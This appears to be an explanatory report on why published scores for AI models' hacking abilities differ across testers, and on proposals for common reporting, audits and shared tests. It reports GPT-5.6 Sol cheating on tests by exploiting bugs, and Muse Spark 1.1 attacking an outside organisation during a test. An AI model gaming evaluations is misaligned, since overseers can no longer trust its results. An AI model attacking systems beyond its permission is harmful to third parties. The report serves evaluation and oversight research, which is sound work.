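*Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training hacking agents, found that a second attempt on NYU CTF Bench raised the share of tasks solved from 2.0% to 3.0% for an ordinary open-weight model, and from 7.7% to 9.6% for a version trained to hack. The effect of extra attempts can be much larger, as when five attempts added about 24 points to GPT-5.5's score on UK AISI's expert CTFs.

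Five attempts also use up to five times as many tokens. To separate the effect of more attempts from that of more tokens, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones under the same total token budget. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that resemble hacking in some ways, rather than cyber tasks. Ten short attempts solved 72.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 65.7% for one long attempt. The short attempts did better only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

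Splitting the token budget among several attempts would presumably work badly on The Last Ones. Dividing 100 million tokens among ten attempts would leave only 10 million for each, and no model has finished the range with so few.

### Scaffolds and settings

Google's Naptime showed in 2024 that a better scaffold could turn near-zero scores into perfect ones, but Google changed several things at once. OpenAI ran a narrower test on SEC-Bench Pro, in which models try to find and trigger 183 known flaws in JavaScript engines. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% as a single agent and 74.3% as a team of four, a difference of about six flaws that could be due to chance.

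Small settings can matter more than extra agents. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* compares two setups for GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar puzzle games. The score tripled, with fewer output tokens, when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it once the model's working memory filled up. The games did not test hacking, but a model that loses its record of what it has already tried would also struggle with a long attack.

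Some settings are not available to outsiders. OpenAI ran its GPT-5 safety tests at maximum verbosity, which was higher than customers could select, and acknowledged that verbosity can affect scores.

XBOW (2025) reported a much larger scaffold effect on hacking. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its High threshold, and XBOW agreed that the model performed as expected on its own. But its performance more than doubled in some cases inside XBOW's penetration-testing platform. XBOW sells that platform, so it benefits from the claim. The result suggests that OpenAI's tests underestimated what a well-equipped user could do with GPT-5, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's verdict was wrong, since twice as many exploits could still fall short of High.

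Two scaffolds with similar scores may also succeed on different tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) found that the agents it tested had complementary strengths, so a model that fails a task in every run with one tester's scaffold may still solve it with another.

### Checkpoints and chance

Results published under the same model name can come from slightly different versions of the model. UK AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview came from different checkpoints, and the newer one did better. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores in earlier cards.

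But different scores do not prove that one checkpoint is stronger. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, making 9 successes in 20. Suppose the checkpoints were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, and all of them would be equally likely. The number of ways that give the earlier checkpoint exactly *x* successes is

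C(10, *x*) × C(10, 9 − *x*),

where C(10, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* attempts from ten. A split of 3 and 6, in either direction, accounts for 50,400 of the possibilities. More lopsided splits account for another 11,720. The probability of a gap at least this large is therefore

62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap this large would occur more than a third of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). The newer checkpoint would have needed to succeed nine times for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

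UK AISI may still be right that the newer checkpoint is better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. UK AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success rate from 30% to 60% on The Last Ones alone. A full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so at that price the test would come to about $4,000 per checkpoint.

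The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.07 for the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 of 10 and GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 in the July system card. GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 lies between its two earlier results on this range, and chance alone could explain the gap between those two results.

### Safeguards

The effect of safeguards is harder to estimate because most people who test capability switch them off and don't repeat the test with them on. In Moonshot's private benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards intervened on a tenth of the tasks and so lowered the model's score by at most ten percentage points. The effect could be much larger on a test of exploit writing, which the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses by default.

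A model may still refuse hacking tasks after the developer's filters are removed, which can lower its score. In the ExploitGym tests, run with safeguards disabled, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 produced 15. Opus 4.7's runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The newer model may have refused some tasks or simply stopped trying sooner, so its low score is weak evidence about its skill.

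### Task selection

Testers often leave out tasks they can't get to work. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks and 869 of ExploitGym's 898, and Anthropic similarly used only part of Cybench. A reader can work out the range of possible scores by assuming that the model would have solved either none of the missing tasks or all of them. For example, a score of 80% on 34 CVE-Bench tasks means between 68% and 83% on all 40.

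Changing the tasks over time is more damaging because it can make trends in scores unreliable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its NYU CTF Bench puzzles in an "original" setup for o3 and earlier models and a "refactored" one for GPT-5 and later models. No model appears in both sets of results. If GPT-5 scored higher than o3, that could reflect a better model, an easier setup or both, so Epoch AI treats the setups as separate benchmarks.

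OpenAI changed the test again for GPT-5.6 because models could already solve most of the old puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set of 63 harder puzzles. This time OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on the new set, where it scored 88.1%, so readers can compare the two models. GPT-5.5's older CTF scores come from a different set of puzzles and aren't comparable with these results.

OpenAI built the new set from puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. That model will have done badly on some of them because of bad luck or a particular weakness, so another model of equal overall ability would probably score higher. The new set is therefore a poor measure of progress since GPT-5.3-Codex.

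Scores on Irregular's FrontierCyber can change even when the model and tester stay the same. The July system card reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 tasks, or about 10%. In Irregular's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, it solved 34 of 226, or 15%, and its success rate on Hard tasks rose from 5% to 17%. Irregular had warned that results from different months would not be comparable.

### Faulty tasks

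Some tasks can't be solved as intended by any model, which lowers the highest achievable score and can make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI corrects for this with caps of 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. The CyberGym cap is 95% because roughly 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, or 17.5%. Under Epoch AI's cap, about 584 of the flaws are exploitable, so the adjusted score is

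157 / (0.65 × 898) = 157 / 583.7 ≈ 26.9%.

If 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable, as the benchmark's creators estimated, Mythos Preview solved between 25% and 29% of the solvable tasks. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits amount to 20.6% if the share is 65%. Mythos Preview still has about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5, because adjusting for the cap raises both scores in the same proportion. The adjustment mainly changes how close the models appear to be to the maximum score. A future model that scored 60% on ExploitGym would already have solved about nine-tenths of the solvable tasks, though it would appear to have plenty of room to improve.

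### Scoring rules

Testers can also score identical behaviour differently. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives a model credit for a capability if it reached that capability in at least one of five runs, while Epoch AI averages over all the runs. A model that reached 4 of the 16 capabilities in four runs and all 16 in the fifth would score 100% under OpenAI's rule and 40% under Epoch AI's.

A model whose results vary a lot from run to run gains more from OpenAI's rule than a consistent one, so changing the rule can change the gap between models. This may help explain why OpenAI's launch post lists Mythos Preview at 74.2% when CAISI's figure was 57%, while the same two sources differ by only two points for Opus 4.8.

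Cheating creates a similar problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test. (METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time.) R&D World gives the results under each rule:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
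| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. How cheating is scored has a smaller effect on a simple success rate. UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, so the scoring of those attempts could change the overall rate by at most 12 percentage points.

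### How to compare two published results

A reader who finds two different scores for a model can work through these steps:

1. Check that both testers asked the same question, such as whether the model can exploit known flaws, find new ones or help people.
2. Check the checkpoint, the safeguards and the scaffold. If any of them differ, the scores describe different systems.
3. Compare the task lists. If one tester used a subset, work out the highest and lowest scores the model could have had on the full set.
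4. Compare the token budget, time limit and number of attempts. If the tester with the larger budget published a curve, read off the score at the smaller budget.
5. Put both scores on the same scoring rule and, if some tasks are impossible, under the same cap.
6. Work out how much of the remaining gap could be chance. With ten attempts each, a gap of fewer than five successes is weak evidence.

GPT-5.5's two ExploitGym scores differ, but they give no good reason to think that the testers disagree. The benchmark's researchers reported that the model succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%), and OpenAI reported 15.1% of 869, or about 131. Both gave the model two hours per task and removed or reduced its safeguards. Even if all 120 successes were among OpenAI's 869 tasks, the researchers' score on those tasks would be only 13.8%. Chance could easily explain the remaining gap of at least 1.3 points,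 or 11 tasks. OpenAI's faster service may also have raised its score, and OpenAI reported the model's highest score across several levels of reasoning effort.

Readers can correct some differences only if the testers published enough detail, and others not at all.

| Difference | Can a reader correct it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Roughly, by dividing by an estimated cap |
| Missing tasks | Only as a range, unless the testers published results for each task |
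| Token budget or time limit | Downwards only, from a published curve |
| Number of attempts, or best run against average | Only with the results of the separate runs |
| Treatment of cheating | Only with a count of the affected runs |
| Checkpoint, scaffold or safeguards | No |

Someone has to rerun the test to resolve the differences in the last row, or to find out how a model would have performed with a larger budget than anyone gave it. Outsiders often can't, because the tasks are private or the developer no longer offers the checkpoint that was tested.

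## Proposals for reporting cyber results in a common form

Readers would have to work out much less for themselves if testers published the same details with every result. Since 2025, researchers and governments have proposed several standard forms and checklists for AI evaluations. Nobody seems to have written one specifically for hacking, but testers could use most of the existing ones for hacking tests.

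### STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consulted 23 experts, including some in government and at AI companies. STREAM has 28 items, which ask a developer to report:

- the threat the test relates to, and which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability
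- how the testers built and scored the test
- the model version, the safeguards and the elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- what the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreement over the results

The last item would have been useful in several of the earlier cases. A developer following it would have to mention a dispute like the one over whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat fully hardened targets. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it well.

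STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote that extending it to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", but no cyber version seems to have appeared. They are probably right about capture-the-flag tasks, which resemble the question sets STREAM covers. Reports on cyber ranges would need extra items, such as whether anyone was defending the network.

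*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the testers. An audit card records who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers also use it to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card suits any kind of risk, including hacking, but leaves the technical details of each test to other guides. It also usefully includes when the result will expire, for instance after the developer trains the model further.

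*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve a different problem. People rarely fill in forms, so the researchers built a website that collects published results and benchmark descriptions, then flags missing settings and conflicting scores. Testers can leave fields blank and still get a usable card.

Each score on the site has a full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the exact metric. For ExploitBench, this path would separate the average share of capabilities from the number of complete exploits. It could also separate OpenAI's best-of-five scores from other testers' averages. However, the software can collect only published information, so it can't recover a token budget that the tester kept private.

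### Guidance from governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government institutes that test AI, with ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside testers to define what they are measuring, check that the benchmark measures it, and record each change they make while eliciting a model's abilities.

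It also recommends that testers who compare models always score the outputs in the same way, but they need not always give each model the same prompts and settings. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that suits a different model may hide its ability. Two testers measuring hacking ability can therefore both follow the guidance, use different scaffolds and get different scores.

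The document covers automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out agent tests, human uplift studies, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, which account for most of the evidence in the cases above. For agent tests, it refers testers to other guides, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which exposed the scoring errors in CVE-Bench.

ISED, the Canadian government's innovation and industry department, contributed a broader paper to the network's work, titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper calls for testers to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It explicitly covers cybersecurity, mainly in its advice on what to withhold.

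In the United States, CAISI drafted a longer guide, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on how reliably agents perform, which matters when an attacker gets only one chance.

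CAISI has a new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it still leads the government's unclassified tests of hacking ability. It is now working on uplift too, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027. American testers may soon have official advice on one of the subjects the network left out.

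The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice comes closest to a legal duty, because companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report their safety tests to the EU's AI Office, and offensive hacking is one of the risks they have to assess. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires tests to show that a result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test (internal validity), carries over to real conditions (external validity), and can be reproduced by others. These reports could help officials compare models, but the public would see only what the companies or the AI Office chose to publish.

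| Proposal | Does it cover hacking? | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No, only chemical and biological benchmarks | Some of its creators, to grade three system cards |
| Audit Cards | Yes, as one of many risks | Its creators, to grade 20 reports |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmarks on any subject | A public website with results from 30 organisations |
| The network's best practice | Question sets, but not ranges or other agent tests | Voluntary, for outside testers |
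| Canada's guidance | Yes, especially what to withhold | Voluntary, for all testers |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks, including those for agents | Voluntary; reflects CAISI's own experience |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Companies that signed it |

### How existing reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. For each benchmark, they counted how many of the applicable items the developer had at least partly satisfied.

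| System card | Best-reported benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 items |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Reporting also varied within a single document. OpenAI satisfied 11 items for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. No developer fully described its elicitation, gave an example question or specified what would prove its conclusions wrong. An incomplete description of elicitation would be especially damaging in a cyber report, because hacking scores can depend heavily on the scaffold.

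The companies published all three system cards before STREAM existed, so these grades do not show that they ignored it. Three of STREAM's own creators assigned the grades. They acknowledge that grading required some judgment, and they let the companies comment before finalising the grades. Reed and colleagues chose three of the more detailed reports available, so other developers might have scored lower.

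One of their examples shows how the format of a test can hide progress, even when the developer reports the format. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct answer each, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

The Audit Cards study is more relevant to hacking because it includes the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by the British and American institutes. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine features, and the average was 0.86. The two joint reports scored about 1.2, and only two other reports scored higher. OpenAI's system card for o1 scored 0.89, and the report on DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22.

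The institutes explained their work better than most developers did, but both of their reports scored zero for integrity, which covers how the testers were chosen and paid. Nearly all the integrity scores were low, and the average was 0.15. Readers often have to work out for themselves why a contractor or an institute might favour a developer.

Reuel and colleagues looked at a much larger sample of about 102,000 results on all subjects. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of cases, so conflicting cyber scores are not unusual.

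### A record of one real result

UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, is a good example for judging how much a short reporting form would add. The table has nine fields, filled in from the post that announced the result.

| Field | What UK AISI published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can the model attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, if someone directs it and gives it access? | – |
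| Checkpoint | Only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" | **The version** |
| Safeguards | Nothing | **Whether they were on, off or reduced** |
| Scaffold | Nothing | **The model's tools, memory and instructions** |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt | – |
| Attempts | 10 | – |
| Success rule | All 32 steps (3 of 10 attempts); also the average number of steps (22) | How the range confirms a step |
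| Uncertainty | The best and worst runs at each token budget | A confidence interval |
| Human baseline | An estimated 20 hours | How UK AISI made the estimate |

Readers can calculate the missing margin of error, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. But the post also doesn't specify the model version, safeguards or scaffold, and readers can't correct for those omissions.

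These omissions matter little for the question UK AISI asked. The model showed it was capable of the attack by finishing it, and stronger elicitation or fewer refusals could only have raised the score. The omissions matter much more for judging whether Mythos Preview is better than another model.

The missing version number misled people. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI published the newer checkpoint's better score in May, by which time Willison had already compared GPT-5.5 with the April result. A version label might have warned him that the April result did not necessarily apply to the model Anthropic was withholding, though it would not have told him how good the newer checkpoint was. UK AISI may not have known in April whether it did, in which case the honest entry would have been "early version, may differ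 from the one partners receive" or "unknown".

Even a complete record would not have explained why the two companies made different release decisions, because those decisions depended largely on private tests that would each have needed a separate record.

### Shared tests

Governments or companies could have one outside body run the same tests on every model, instead of asking every tester to describe its methods. Irregular's CyScenarioBench already works roughly like this.

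The US government has the most ambitious plan. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models' cyber abilities. If the agencies use the same tasks and settings for every developer, officials will have better comparisons than anyone else, but the public may never see them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the government could be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. In September, a coalition of advocates signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged President Trump to publish the White House's voluntary AI framework.

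NIST is also building a more open system. Its programme tests models on hidden data, so developers can't train on the answers (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The first tests cover image analysis in areas such as quantum science, not hacking. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because there are so few tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

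Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark to measure how much damage a jailbreak allows. The benchmark could make claims about safeguards easier to compare, but it would not show how well the underlying models hack.

A common form can reveal differences in tasks, attempts and scaffolds, but a shared test removes them. However, any flaw in the outside body's tasks or scaffold then affects every result. With a common form, testers can use different methods, and readers can notice when the method affects the result. The two work best together, with the outside body publishing a full record of its test.

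### External audits and the White House accord

An external auditor can see evidence that a company would not publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published reports alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain work if auditing spread.

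The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the whole company as well as the model. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

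An audit could, for example, test the evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra. The best evidence was an attack on a browser and an operating system that OpenAI would not name. An auditor could inspect the exploits, confirm which protections were on and check how much OpenAI's experts had helped, then publish a conclusion without revealing the security flaws.

Audits would not necessarily make verdicts consistent. If auditors check each company against its own policy, OpenAI could pass by rating a model Critical, and Anthropic could pass because its policy has no cyber threshold. The auditors' conclusions would be comparable only if they used a common standard.

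The United States has taken a step towards audits but not towards that standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

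The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
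| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The "minimum standards" also would not oblige companies to report their hacking scores in the same way. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which would help prevent incidents like Muse Spark 1.1's attack on an outside organisation during a test.

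The quality of the auditors is another worry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who can do audits, but the concern is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

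A common reporting standard could still come out of the accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. This body could require its members to publish the same types of information about each cyber test. But because the members would write the rules, they might leave out of the standard whatever they least wanted to disclose.

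### Objections to fuller reporting

The most serious objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. ISED accepts that testers can't safely release some cyber tasks. It recommends that they explain how they built and checked the tasks, and perhaps give invented examples. They can share more with trusted governments, and tell the developer about specific weaknesses so that it can fix them. STREAM similarly proposes that a developer leave out the dangerous details, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card.

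Most of the nine fields in the record above would not help an attacker. The scaffold is the main exception, since a good one can make an available model much better at hacking. A tester could describe the scaffold's general features, such as whether the model had a debugger and kept a full record of its work, without publishing the code.

Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under strict agreements. For AI, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices. This addresses the concern well for training methods and unreleased models. A company would find it harder to justify keeping the number of attempts secret.

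A fair objection to the longer checklists is that a 28-item form for every benchmark would add work for developers, who write system cards under tight commercial deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues think a clear template could save time, because staff would not have to decide each time what to include. Reuel and colleagues are less optimistic about manual forms, which duplicate work and have not been widely adopted, so they collect as much information as possible automatically.

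Anyone who runs a hacking test already knows the token budget and the number of attempts, and could report them in minutes. Narrowing the uncertainty in the result costs money because it takes more runs. A common form should therefore require testers to state how uncertain their results are, but not require them all to reach the same precision.

Publishing tasks can also ruin a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. ISED warns that developers can also use published tasks to generate similar training material, so testers may have to keep a large proportion of tasks private, though how large is still an open question. A common form avoids most of this problem because it describes the test without reproducing it. Reed and colleagues add that a single example question tells readers a lot while leaving the rest of the benchmark private.

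Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes like the ones in CVE-Bench. An independent reviewer with confidential access could check them instead, as long as the tester published the reviewer's findings.

If regulators or customers judged companies by how many of the form's fields they completed, some companies would fill them with little of substance. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or hold back new methods, and wants templates to stay flexible. Flexible templates make results harder to compare, so a sensible compromise would be a short list of fixed fields, like the nine above, followed by as much explanation as the test needs.

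A table of numbers can make results look more exact and more comparable than they are. ISED wants nearly all results to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the interval runs from 74% to 89%. CAISI has proposed a statistical method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrated it on 22 leading models, though on general benchmarks rather than hacking tests.

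Better statistics address only part of the problem. The interval of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview accounts for chance variation across ten attempts on one simulated network. It doesn't account for the possibility that the network was easier to attack than a typical company's, which is probably the larger uncertainty for anyone judging the risk. Testers can't calculate that uncertainty from their results, so they have to describe how the test differs from a real attack, as UK AISI did when it noted that its simulated network had no defenders.
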